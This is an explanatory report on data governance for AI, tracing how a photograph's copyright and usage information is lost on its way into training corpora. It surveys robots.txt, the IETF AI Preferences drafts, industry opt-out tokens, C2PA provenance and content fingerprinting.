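# Data governance for AI systems: machine-readable usage rules, provenance records and audits

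## What data governance for AI has to control

Data governance for AI means deciding which data developers may use to build and run AI systems, on what terms, and how outsiders can check that developers complied. It is needed because much of the text and most of the images used to build today's large models come from the public web, where software called a crawler fetches pages in bulk. The people who wrote the text or took the pictures rarely hear about it. Some do not mind, but others object or would agree for a fee, and many hold copyright in the work. Developers do not ask each owner because there are billions of items, so respecting owners' terms depends largely on whether information about the owner and the terms stays attached to an item as it moves. This information is usually lost at identifiable steps, which the example of one photograph can show.

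### A photograph on its way into a model

Suppose a photographer sells an online shop the right to show her picture of a dining chair on its own site. The contract stays in someone's inbox, and only the embedded metadata travels with the picture. This metadata consists of fields in the image file where the photographer can enter her name and a copyright notice (EXIF and IPTC are two common formats).

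Shop software may delete those fields before any crawler arrives. *Can Compressing an Image Remove Copyright Information?*, by the image-compression vendor ShortPixel, explains that compression can remove the copyright notice and the creator's name, and that ShortPixel's own command-line script does so by default. In the developer forum thread *Shopify CDN stripping IPTC metadata of images*, the merchant Rolands_Kundzins reported that Shopify strips IPTC fields from product photos. One merchant's complaint proves little about shops in general, but the IPTC writes in *Google reminds publishers and merchants not to strip metadata from images* that it has been asking website publishers to stop for years. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), Lee, Hong and colleagues studied samples from CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion image links with captions. They found that about 2.3 per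 cent of the English-language entries still led to a picture with a copyright field, though nobody knows how many had one originally.

Other sites, such as a marketplace, a price-comparison page and a blog, copy the photo of the chair. Each copy has its own web address and caption, and is subject to site rules that a stranger wrote. The photographer has little influence on the rules even in the original shop. Lawenda notes in *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) that site owners often do not hold the rights in what they publish. On hosted shop platforms, the platform, not the site owner, writes robots.txt, the file that lists the paths a website asks crawlers not to visit.

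The most important crawler here belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes the results roughly every month for anyone to use. By 2022, a single release covered around 3 billion pages, according to Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues in *LAION-5B*. Lawenda calls Common Crawl the main source of web data for training AI models. Its crawler, CCBot, follows robots.txt, so a shop that blocks CCBot rarely appears in the archive. The chair's shop does not block it. At this stage, the picture is still linked to its page, so it can be traced back to a credit line or the shop's terms of service.

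Corpus builders then extract the parts of each page they need. The best documented case is LAION, a non-profit whose lists of image links remain the most common open source of image-text pairs, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs behind CLIP, its model for matching pictures with texts, so we can only suppose that closed corpora were built in a similar way. For LAION-5B, the builders used Common Crawl's metadata files, which hold each page's links and image tags without the rest of the page. From each image tag they kept the address of the image file and the alt text, a short description that screen readers read aloud in place of the picture, but they did not keep the address of the page.

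Lee and colleagues rightly treat this as a central gap because image files are often hosted by a content delivery network, a company that stores and delivers files for many websites. The terms of service of amazonaws.com do not show what the shop or the photographer allows.

The LAION team next downloaded the candidates and removed entries with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. They then used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its image (the score is a cosine similarity, at most 1) and discarded English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. These steps reduced about 50 billion candidates to just under 6 billion. None of these filters checked who owned an image or the terms for its use. The team also ran a watermark detector, but to flag unsuitable training images rather than to identify owners. Beaumont (2022), in *LAION-5B*, the post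 that announced the dataset, calls watermarked images "a big problem when training generative models" and offers the watermark scores so that users can remove those images.

The same post lists the columns of the release, and none is for author, licence or page. About seven months earlier, LAION had still kept a licence column, though not the other two. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, writes that this column held the name of a Creative Commons licence, one of the standard public licences for free sharing, if the software found one in the image data, and a question mark if it didn't.

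Deduplication might have dealt with the copies of the chair photo, but in the 2021 set it merged only entries with the same address and caption, so the marketplace's copy counted as a different picture. Webster, Simon and colleagues (2023), in *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B*, compared the image content instead and found that roughly 700 million entries in the English part of LAION-5B, about a third, were duplicates. If the copies stay, the photographer has to find every one of them to get her picture out. If someone merges them, the copy that survives may not be the one on the page with her terms.

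LAION publishes a list of links and captions, so anyone who wants to train on the images must download them again. Lee and colleagues point out that the downloader for CommonPool, a similar dataset, does not by default identify itself as any crawler that websites block. An online shop that has blocked Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, since Common Crawl's visit therefore still receives requests that its block does not cover. In *Questions, answered*, LAION says that it does not crawl websites and that Common Crawl, which did, respected robots.txt. This answer covers the web pages but not the images. Schuhmann describes fetching the images directly from their hosts, which set off abuse alerts from the tools that protect websites, and his list of filtering steps includes no check of robots.txt.

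Developers often train on selections from such a list or mix it with other data. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used several subsets of LAION-5B, including one of high-resolution pictures and one of pictures that a model had rated as attractive. Each subset is a separate table that others can copy and combine, and corrections to the original list do not automatically carry over to it. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) reports that LAION released a cleaned list of about 5.5 billion pairs after the discovery of links to suspected child sexual abuse material. But LAION says it cannot act on past releases that circulate through file sharing.

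In training, the chair shifts the model's parameters very slightly, along with many other examples, and the parameters contain no entry for the chair, its owner or its source. There is also no reliable way to remove its effect afterwards. "Unlearning" attempts to remove particular content from a trained model, but Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* that it offers no effective redress once a developer has released the parameters to the public.

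### When an assistant reads the page itself

A model can also use the shop's page about the chair without having trained on it. When somebody asks an AI assistant for a linen dining chair, a fetcher, which is software that opens a page at the moment of the question, reads the shop's page and passes the contents to the model. In this process, called grounding, the model receives documents to answer from and its parameters don't change. The fetcher has the page's address and can check the site's current rules, both of which the training corpus lost. If the shop changes a rule today, the fetcher can take account of it on the next visit. With grounding, the link to the source is lost at the end, when the assistant shows the photograph or repeats the description without naming the source.

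A shop may want AI assistants to find it, as it wants search engines to, but still object to training. Lawenda reports that the Czech shop platform Shoptet gives its customers separate settings for search, AI answers and AI training, and forbids only training by default. A rule that covers only training does not restrict fetching pages for AI answers. A shop that blocks every AI crawler to prevent training may also disappear from assistants' answers.

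### Rules, records and audits

Three kinds of tool address these losses. A usage rule is any statement, binding or not, of what others may do with a piece of data. It is meant to restore the lost terms by letting the photographer or the shop state them in a form that software can parse, either for the whole site or inside the image file, so that a developer need not track down a contract. A provenance record is structured information on a dataset's sources, the rights in them and how people have handled the data since. It would restore the page address and the licence column, and it would document lineage, the chain of steps that links a finished dataset or model to the original pages. Some of this would take little work. Lee and colleagues recommend that future releases include the page on which each picture appeared, which would add one column to the existing table.

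Audits check whether a developer has ignored the rule or gotten the record wrong. An auditor samples the corpus or examines the company's procedures, then compares the findings with what the owners allowed. But an audit can't recover information that was never recorded. Lee and colleagues, for example, could not thoroughly check CommonPool against websites' terms of service because the corpus held only the addresses of the image files.

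### Preferences, barriers and licences

A usage preference has no force of its own, but owners can also use access barriers and licences. An access barrier is a technical measure, such as a login or a network that refuses to serve a crawler, and it works whether or not the visitor agrees with it. EU law also protects some barriers, because copyright law there forbids circumventing technical protection measures, as Mondaq's *EU's AI Code of Practice* points out. A licence permits specified uses that copyright otherwise reserves to the owner, so a use outside its terms may infringe. Creative Commons licences are the familiar example, but they fit AI training badly. Noroozian and colleagues object that these licences were meant to spread content and do not specify preferences about what others use it for.

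Taken by itself, robots.txt is a preference. Martijn Koster devised the format in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *RFC 9309*, the specification of 2022, write that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". For real control they recommend authentication, in other words a login. A small file for the chair shop might read:

```
User-agent: CCBot
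Disallow: /photos/
Allow: /photos/press/
```

`User-agent` names the crawler. `Disallow` is a request not to fetch any address on the site that begins with /photos/, and `Allow` makes an exception for the press pictures. Where both match an address, the longer path applies, so CCBot may fetch /photos/press/chair.jpg (14 matching characters against 8) but not /photos/chair.jpg. A crawler with another name looks for rules under its own name, then for rules under an asterisk, which covers all other crawlers. This file has neither, so no rules apply to that crawler. If the file is missing, a crawler may visit everything.

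A robots.txt file covers only the host that serves it, so if the shop keeps its pictures with a delivery network, the file on the network's host applies to the photograph. The format has no field for the owner of a single picture or for the purpose of a visit. A site operator has to infer the purpose from the crawler's name. Noroozian and colleagues consider this too crude, since blocks against AI companies can also affect researchers and web archives. Newer website signals are meant to add purposes.

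### The law behind the signals

A preference can acquire legal force from outside, and in the European Union it can do so through copyright. EU law uses the term text and data mining for the automated analysis of text and other data, and much of the European debate about AI training takes place under that heading. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, in the title *Measures to Adapt Exceptions and Limitations to the Digital and Cross-Border Environment*, obliges member states to permit copying of lawfully accessible works for this purpose. Under Article 4(3) the permission lapses where rightsholders have "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online. Such a statement is a reservation of rights, or opt-out. (Article 3 contains a separate exception for scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions,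 with no opt-out.)

The burden therefore lies with the owner, which makes it serious when a reservation is lost along the way. If a photographer's reservation was in metadata that has been deleted, or on a page whose address nobody kept, the developer will not see it. The required form of a reservation is also unsettled. Lawenda finds no harmonised standard, and courts have disagreed about whether statements in ordinary language are enough.

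The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts duties on the developer. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and complying with rights reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. Open-source providers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties but not from these two.

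Neither duty gives the photographer an official check on her own picture. Under the European Commission's *Recital 108*, the AI Office monitors whether a provider has met its obligations but does not check the training data work by work. The rules' geographic reach is also uncertain. Copyright law applies where the copying happens, whereas the AI Act applies to any model offered in the EU and tries to reach training elsewhere. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, counts this mismatch among the most prominent issues the Act has raised.

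In the United States, courts decide case by case whether the fair use defence covers training, so an owner's opt-out does not settle the matter in advance. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of two 2025 rulings on Anthropic and Meta, judges accepted training on copyrighted works as fair use, but the alleged collection of pirated copies remained in dispute. This shifts attention to how a developer obtained the data.

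### What makes a standard open

Under either legal system, a machine-readable rule is useful only if the people who write it and the people who program crawlers interpret it the same way, so open standards have attracted interest. An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement and whose maintainers work through an open process, so that outsiders can contest a change before it takes effect. The robots.txt specification by Koster and colleagues is one example. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body for the internet, put the text through public review and published it as the consensus of its community. Companies can still help write an open standard, and three of the four robots.txt authors give Google as their address. LAION's list of columns is also public, and anyone may copy it, but it belongs to a single project, which could drop the licence column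 between one release and the next.

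## Usage rules that a website publishes for machines

Because robots.txt has no field for a crawler's purpose, AI companies run separate crawlers for different purposes. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to collect training data and OAI-SearchBot for search results, so a shop can block GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search. The shop can't make this choice if it doesn't know a crawler's name or what its operator uses it for. At a workshop on AI opt-outs, whose report the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) hosts, participants complained that publishers have to find out from each AI vendor how to opt out, then keep watching for new vendors and changed policies. Participants on both sides of the argument over training quickly agreed that this arrangement helped nobody.

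In early 2025 the IETF started a working group called AI Preferences to write a common vocabulary for websites' preferences about how AI systems use their content. Its two main texts are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months unless someone renews them. The vocabulary draft defines the categories of use, and the attachment draft covers where a website puts its statement.

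### Categories and values

Version 08 of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, September 2026) defines three categories: AI training, AI use and search. Version 07, published less than a month earlier, contained only training and search. Both versions open with a notice that the contents do not reflect the group's consensus.

The label `train-ai` stands for AI training, which means "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model". An asset is any digital file or stream of data. A model counts as generative if people use it, or can obtain it, to produce synthetic content. Models for classification, ranking or scoring do not count, even if they write out reasons for their output. If the shop from the earlier example refuses AI training on its photograph of a dining chair, a company can still use the photograph to train a classifier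 that sorts furniture by style without violating that preference.

AI use (`ai-use`) means giving an asset to a generative model as input "where the asset is not directly provided by the user", which includes grounding.

Search (`search`) covers applications whose main purpose is to pick out assets and send users to them. Each result must link to where the search engine found the asset, and any excerpt must help the user judge whether the result is relevant. Translated excerpts and excerpts read aloud still count as search, but generated summaries do not.

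The search category overrides the other two. A shop that writes `train-ai=n, search=y` therefore still lets a search engine train AI models on its pages, as long as the engine uses the models and their output only for search in this narrow sense. A generated summary that the engine puts above the links falls under AI use, for which this shop has stated no preference.

Software that reads the statement assigns each category one of three values: allowed (`y`), disallowed (`n`) or, if the site has not mentioned the category, unknown. Keller and Thomson do not say how developers should treat an unknown preference. They let developers decide whether to follow a known one, and they expect a contract that permits a use to override a general refusal. One passage would require anyone who distributes a model to pass on the preferences attached to its training data, but the group has not decided whether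 to keep that passage.

In the EU, developers can supplement the copyright opt-out with a promise by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains that signatories commit to following machine-readable preferences, and that they include most of the largest American and European model developers. Cooper, a former IETF chair, directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, which works on technology policy.

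### Attaching a preference to a page

Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, give a website two places for its statement. One is an HTTP header, a line of information that the server sends ahead of the file itself. The other is a new line in robots.txt. Both carry the name `Content-Usage`. In robots.txt, the chair shop might write:

```
User-Agent: *
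Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /photos/press/ train-ai=y
```

The shop lets crawlers fetch everything but refuses training on everything except its press pictures. As with `Allow` and `Disallow`, the line with the longest matching path applies, which can surprise site owners. If the last line were `/photos/press/ search=y`, it would seem to replace the general refusal for the press pictures rather than add to it, leaving the training preference there unknown.

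A crawler with its own group in robots.txt ignores the group under the asterisk, so if the shop has a separate group for GPTBot, it has to repeat the `Content-Usage` lines there. A path that a crawler may not fetch carries no usage preference. A change to the rules takes effect only after the crawler has read the new robots.txt and fetched the page again, so it doesn't apply to copies fetched earlier.

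The header can differ between two photographs in the same directory, which makes it more precise than a rule for the whole directory. But it isn't part of the image file, so anyone who saves only the file loses it. Illyes and Thomson expect preferences embedded in the file to stay with it more reliably, though they define no format for them.

Suppose now that the shop's delivery network sends this header with every image, including the press picture of the chair:

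```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

The shop's robots.txt allows training on that picture, but the network's header disallows it. Under Keller and Thomson's rule, a developer with no other way to settle the conflict applies the most restrictive statement in each category. Training is therefore disallowed. Search is allowed, because the header allows it and robots.txt doesn't disallow it. AI use is unknown, because neither mentions it.

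This rule protects owners from a permission given carelessly, but it also lets a network cancel a permission that the shop meant to give. The developer cannot tell whether the shop or the network speaks for the photographer. Keller and Thomson warn that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from a server. A refusal of training that the photographer posts on her own website helps protect the shop's copy only if the developer knows that the two files show the same picture.

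Small errors in notation can cancel a refusal. The table shows how software should interpret four headers that a shop owner might write with the same intention.

| Header value | Training | Search |
|---|---|---|
| `train-ai=n, search=y` | disallowed | allowed |
| `train-ai=no, search=y` | unknown | allowed |
| `train-ai=n, search=y, train-ai` | unknown | allowed |
| `Train-AI=n, search=y` | unknown | unknown |

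The only valid answers are `y` and `n`, so `no` has no meaning. In the third row the label appears twice, and the last occurrence counts, although it has no usable value. The capital letters in the fourth row do the most damage because the software can't parse the line and discards the valid preference on search along with the faulty one. Under Keller and Thomson's rules, only the parsing failure counts as an error, and the specification provides no way to warn the owner. In the EU, where the owner has to opt out, a developer could treat "unknown" as permission.

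### Content Signals and TDMRep

Websites can publish usage rules without waiting for the IETF. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, published its Content Signals Policy on 24 September 2025, according to 日高 (2026), *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案*, an article on a Japanese marketing firm's blog. The policy also uses robots.txt, with a line such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. A third label, `ai-input`, covers pages that a model reads while generating an answer. Cloudflare supplies a comment for the file declaring that any restriction is an express reservation of rights under Article 4 of the EU's Copyright Directive.

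Cloudflare's labels resemble the IETF group's, but software that looks for `train-ai=n` won't recognize `ai-train=no`. Keller and Thomson allow other formats if they have a clearly defined mapping to the group's vocabulary. The group also received Cloudflare's scheme as an individual submission, *AIPREF Content Signals* (IETF, 2025).

The Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) follows EU copyright law more closely. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body, developed it for the opt-out in Article 4. A site sets `tdm-reservation` to 1 to reserve its rights, or to 0 not to. The setting can go in an HTTP header, in a page's code, or in a file called tdmrep.json at a fixed address, which lists the paths concerned. The site can also link to a policy with contact details and licence terms, so a developer who is refused knows whom to ask. A value of 1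 covers all text and data mining, so a publisher who wants to allow some kinds and refuse others has to explain that in the policy.

### One name for all crawlers

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a different design to the IETF. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, adds no new kind of line to robots.txt. He reuses the `User-Agent` line, which normally names a crawler, and puts a "policy token" there that names a purpose:

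```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /photos/press/
```

In this group, `Disallow` expresses a preference against AI training and `Allow` expresses a preference for it. Path matching is unchanged, so the longer rule applies to /photos/press/chair.jpg and the shop agrees to training on that picture. It refuses training on all its other pictures. The group does not restrict fetching, so a training crawler that respects it may still download the whole site. A shop that wants to prevent this has to block the crawler by name or refuse its requests at the server.

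The token `__usage_ai-training` has an advantage over `Content-Usage` because existing robots.txt software can read it. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's robots.txt parser discards lines it doesn't recognise. But a `User-Agent` line with an unfamiliar name is ordinary robots.txt, and the token contains only letters, underscores and hyphens, which the standard permits in crawler names. A company can use its parser to check whether its own crawler may fetch the picture, then repeat the check with `__usage_ai-training` as the crawler's name. If the second check returns no, the company keeps the picture out of training.

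A robots.txt parser needs one extra check to handle Kelley's token. When a parser finds no group for a name, it normally falls back on the group under the asterisk, but Sasson notes that this group can never match the token. The exclusion is sensible, because the token isn't a crawler. If the fallback applied, a shop that wrote `Allow: /` under an asterisk ten years ago to welcome search engines would have consented to AI training, and one that wrote `Disallow: /` to save bandwidth would have refused it. With the exclusion, a robots.txt file from before the proposal contains no preference about AI training, and owners who object have to add the new group.

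Under Kelley's proposal, site owners have to add a usage preference only once. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Kelley's goals include letting site owners set preferences for individual paths and not making them restate existing rules. With `Content-Usage`, a file with groups for twenty crawlers needs the preference in all twenty.

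### What the four companies have promised

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced support on the day Kelley submitted his draft, and he wrote to the group's mailing list about Anthropic's plans. None of the four companies was reading the token yet, and their plans differ in timing and in what a refusal will cover.

| Company | Start | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Google | early 2027 | no training of future Gemini models, and no grounding in Gemini Apps or Vertex AI |
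| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | no training; grounding has its own setting |
| OpenAI | "in the coming months" | no training of its foundation models; existing crawler rules continue |
| Anthropic | work has begun, no date | no training; no further details |

Google interprets the shared token most broadly. Sites can already use Google's robots.txt name, Google-Extended, to refuse both the training of Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for developers. According to Sasson, if a site uses the shared token without mentioning Google-Extended, Google will treat the site as having blocked Google-Extended too. A shop that objects only to training would then also lose its place in the Gemini app's grounded answers. It could explicitly allow Google-Extended, but this would presumably permit both uses, because Google documents no way to keep grounding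 while refusing training. Google Search is not affected, and its AI answers, called AI Overviews and AI Mode, have a separate opt-out in Google's tools for site owners.

Microsoft lets website owners set separate preferences for AI training and grounding. Its new grounding preference applies page by page and allows grounding unless the owner objects. An intermediate setting, DisallowExtended, permits grounding in Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, but not in the grounding service it sells to other businesses. Owners can also set the training preference for a single page, and that setting overrides robots.txt. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Microsoft product manager Krishna Madhavan, who promises that sites can refuse training, grounding or both and remain eligible for Bing's search results.

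The change carries a risk for sites that already object to AI use. Until now they could use two older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to keep Microsoft from using their pages for AI. Microsoft will stop treating these tags as AI preferences on 1 March 2027. Before then, if it finds a new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags on the entire site. An owner who tries the new preferences on a few pages first would therefore remove the protection from all the others.

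OpenAI commits in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* to keeping the existing crawler controls alongside the shared signal. Sasson notes that OpenAI has not explained which takes precedence if a site refuses training through the token but allows GPTBot. The refusal would take precedence under the vocabulary draft's general rule, but Kelley's token is not part of that draft and OpenAI has not promised to apply the rule.

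Sasson writes that Anthropic had announced nothing by 30 October, but Rijo quotes a mailing-list message from that day in which Kelley wrote that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft". Perhaps Sasson counted only company announcements.

### Cooper's objections

Cooper first objects to the procedure. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, which receives more than 1,000 a year, and none has formal standing until a group takes it up. The AI Preferences group had not considered Kelley's draft when the companies committed to it, though the group had adopted an attachment draft with a similar mechanism. Cooper grants that this may not matter much in practice. If the largest companies read the token and site owners use it, it could become the usual way to refuse training, whatever the IETF decides. But the order matters to outsiders, because they will be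 commenting on something that four companies have already promised to build.

Cooper also finds the token too narrow. Kelley borrows the vocabulary draft's definition of training but not its definition of search, even though Google and Microsoft, which run almost the entire web search market, support his proposal. The two companies could have given sites a simple way to declare "search: yes; AI training: no". Cooper also argues that the industry's attention has moved from training to inference (what a model does when it answers a question), which the token does not cover.

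The companies all made their announcements before her article appeared, so they weren't responding to it. Microsoft's grounding preference meets part of the objection, but it applies only at Microsoft. Google's approach rather strengthens the objection. Because the token has no category for answer-time use, Google has set its own rule for that use when a site refuses training, and the same three lines in robots.txt will have different effects on Gemini and Copilot. OpenAI writes that it will continue to adapt its practices as the standards discussions develop, which could include adding categories, though it doesn't promise to add any.

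### Why training was easier to define

The group's difficulties help explain why Kelley's proposal covers only training. Even that category took several attempts to define. digitalmedusa recounts in *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy* that the group began with text and data mining as a broad category, moved to "automated processing" and then narrowed it to AI training. An early definition covered the production of a foundation model, a large model on which developers build many products. A later one covered producing or refining any model that can generate content. Keller and Thomson now ask only whether someone uses the asset to change a generative model's parameters, which is a fairly clear yes-or-no question.

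Search is hard to define in usage rules. An IETF update on the AIPREF working group notes that search engines use AI throughout their processing, whatever the user eventually sees. A shop that refused all AI processing might therefore disappear from search results, which few shops want. The update concludes that preferences should concern the purpose of the processing, not the tools used. This is a sensible principle, but a single results page can serve several purposes. It may show a link to a product, two sentences from the shop's description and a generated paragraph that makes a visit to the shop unnecessary. The definition of search has to distinguish the excerpt from the generated paragraph. The IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01* (2026) records that participants at the group's April 2026 meeting had two competing proposals for search and asked the editors to combine them. They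 also asked for specific objections on translation, transcription and the limits of excerpts.

Answer-time use has caused the most trouble. Open Future, where Keller works, has published useful accounts of the process, though as a participant in it. Open Future (2026) reports that two positions on a category for inference proved irreconcilable in 2025, and that the editors kept a broad category in the draft and later renamed it AI use. The group's last call in September 2025, a final round of objections before a text moves on, failed. At a meeting in Zürich in October, members tried defining uses by a system's outputs instead of its inputs, as Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) describes. By November the group was "back to square one", according to the IETF's automatically generated *Session Summary* (2025). In March 2026 the group's co-chair Mark Nottingham told members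 that many of the contentious terms were gone from the vocabulary, according to IETF minutes (2026).

AI use was still missing in August 2026 and returned in September, but it is unclear whether it covers links that users paste. Suppose a customer pastes the address of the chair shop's page into an assistant and asks whether the chair is worth the price. If pasting a link counts as providing the page directly, this falls outside AI use and `ai-use=n` does not apply. The preference does apply if the customer asks without a link and the assistant finds the page itself, even though the fetcher may read the same page and the assistant may give the same answer. The shop loses the same visit either way, so a publisher has good reason to want both cases covered, although one can argue that a customer who pastes a link has chosen the source, much as she would in a browser.

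Cooper reported in early November 2026 that the group was close to settling the definition of training and had provisionally agreed on most of the definition of search. The dispute over answer-time use continued. The group had aimed to send its specifications for approval in August, but in mid-September the vocabulary still included its notice about the lack of consensus.

The next full IETF meeting was in San Francisco in November. According to the IETF's mailing list archive, Nottingham circulated a draft agenda for the group's session there on 6 November, when members were discussing Kelley's draft. Nottingham also polled members about a further meeting in February 2027, when Microsoft plans to start honouring the token.

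## Rules attached to a work, and licences that machines can read

When another site copies a picture, the preferences set on the original website don't go with it. To cover the copies, a photographer can embed a rule in the photograph before she delivers it, or enter the rule in a register that developers consult.

### Rules inside the file

The simplest way to attach a rule to a work is a metadata field. The IPTC, which maintains a widely used metadata standard for photographs, created a Data Mining property with the PLUS Coalition, a group that standardises licence information for images. The photographer chooses from a fixed list of values that includes a general permission, a refusal of AI training and a refusal of all data mining except search indexing. Anyone with a metadata editor can later change a refusal into a permission without leaving a trace in the file.

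The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a specification that makes such changes detectable. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, C2PA software attaches a manifest, which is a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The signature ties the manifest to that file. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has also defined a statement on whether others may use the file for AI training or data mining. If the marketplace altered that statement, the signature would no longer match.

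*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, a critical paper from 2026, finds only two security claims in the C2PA specifications. Software can detect tampering with the manifest, and it can detect changes to the file outside an "exclusion range", a set of positions that the check skips. The paper calls for a check that covers every bit, including metadata from outside C2PA. Without such a check, someone may be able to change the IPTC field of a signed photograph and leave the signature valid. A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer owns the picture, so the marketplace could sign its own copy and permit training.

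### What platforms do with embedded metadata

A platform can also delete the whole manifest. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters generated a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it contained a C2PA manifest and posted it to eight large platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the manifest, including several owned by Google, Meta and Microsoft, which sit on C2PA's steering committee. The reporters tested only one clip, so the result can't establish how often platforms remove manifests.

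Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a larger test, reported in *Drowning in AI Slop*. They uploaded the output of ten AI generators to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61 per cent of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and commonly stripped the signals afterwards. A platform may therefore read the metadata for its own purposes but publish a copy without it, which is the copy a crawler finds.

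Platforms also look for different formats. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, which discusses tests by the online publication Indicator in March 2026, infers that Instagram checks the IPTC field for AI-generated media but ignores C2PA, while LinkedIn does the reverse.

All these tests used marks that identify content as AI-generated, not marks that refuse permission for AI training. The finding on deletion also applies to refusals, because deleting the manifest deletes any refusal stored in it. The labelling rate does not apply, because a platform that checks for AI-generated images has no particular reason to check for refusals.

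These losses matter to a dispute over the list of generally agreed opt-out formats that the European Commission is drawing up. Companies that signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice will be expected to follow the formats on the list. In *Copyright & AI*, published on a technology industry site, De Champris (2026) argues that none of the seven candidates is fit for purpose. He objects to CAWG's format, and to metadata in files generally, because others can alter or strip it and it can't reliably show who owns a work. His industry would bear the cost of compliance, but the upload tests support his point that metadata can be stripped.

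Supporters of C2PA mostly accept that credentials get removed, and they blame the platforms. *C2PA Investigations* (2025), written by a blogger who calls himself a fan, describes great difficulty finding a published photograph with its credentials intact and calls for publishing software to stop removing them. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) also lists having platforms and editing tools preserve credentials as a possible remedy.

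Developers can also recover a deleted manifest. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a method by Collomosse and Parsons that starts with an invisible watermark in the picture. The watermark contains a short identifier, and a shared ledger links that identifier to the manifest's address. Because an attacker could copy the watermark into another picture, the manifest also stores a fingerprint, φ_ref, which a neural network computed from the original. Software computes the fingerprint φ_q of the picture it has found and accepts the manifest only if

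‖φ_q − φ_ref‖ ≤ R

The left side is the distance between the two fingerprints, and R is the largest distance that still counts as a match. Recompressing or slightly cropping a picture barely changes its fingerprint, whereas a different picture's fingerprint should be much farther away than R. But the photographer has to add the watermark before she delivers the picture, so the method can't help with copies already in circulation.

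### Recognising a copy by its content

Anyone with a copy of a file can compute its International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an ISO standard since 2024, so the file needs no watermark. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a blog post in favour of the approach, lists five parts of the code. If the marketplace has shrunk the chair photograph, converted it from JPEG to WebP and dropped its metadata, the parts should compare with the original's as follows.

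| Part | Computed from | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Code | descriptive metadata, where available | missing or different |
| Semantic-Code | what the content means | similar |
| Content-Code | what the picture looks like | nearly identical |
| Data-Code | the file's raw bytes | different |
| Instance-Code | the exact file, as an integrity check | different |

The Content-Code identifies the copy. Pan's draft for the ISO standard, *ISCC-UNIT Content-Code Image*, requires it to withstand format conversion, scaling, compression and minor edits, which it does by ignoring detail. The software reduces the picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels and separates the coarse patterns of light and dark from the fine ones. In the basic 64-bit version, it keeps 64 coarse patterns and writes a 1 for each whose value is above the median and a 0 for the others. Shrinking a photograph hardly affects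 these patterns. If 3 of the 64 bits differ, the two codes still agree on 95 per cent of them, whereas the codes of two unrelated pictures would agree on about half by chance.

Users of the codes must decide how many bits can differ in a match. A high limit catches heavily edited copies, but it may also catch another photographer's picture of the same chair against a white wall. The claim in the Wolters Kluwer post that copying and reformatting cannot alter the fingerprint is therefore too strong. Nobody can strip the fingerprint from a file, but a large enough edit changes it.

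### The European Commission's registry study

A code helps the photographer only if developers can look it up in a registry to find her wishes. In April 2025 the Commission awarded a contract for a feasibility study of such a registry, with an estimated value of €300,000 according to the Publications Office of the EU. It published the results in July 2026. Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that the researchers combined desk research with interviews, a survey and a workshop. They found existing opt-out mechanisms "frequently fragmented, unevenly implemented" and often ineffective, and noted that developers receive contradictory signals. They concluded that an EU registry based on fingerprints could help, especially where metadata is missing or unreliable.

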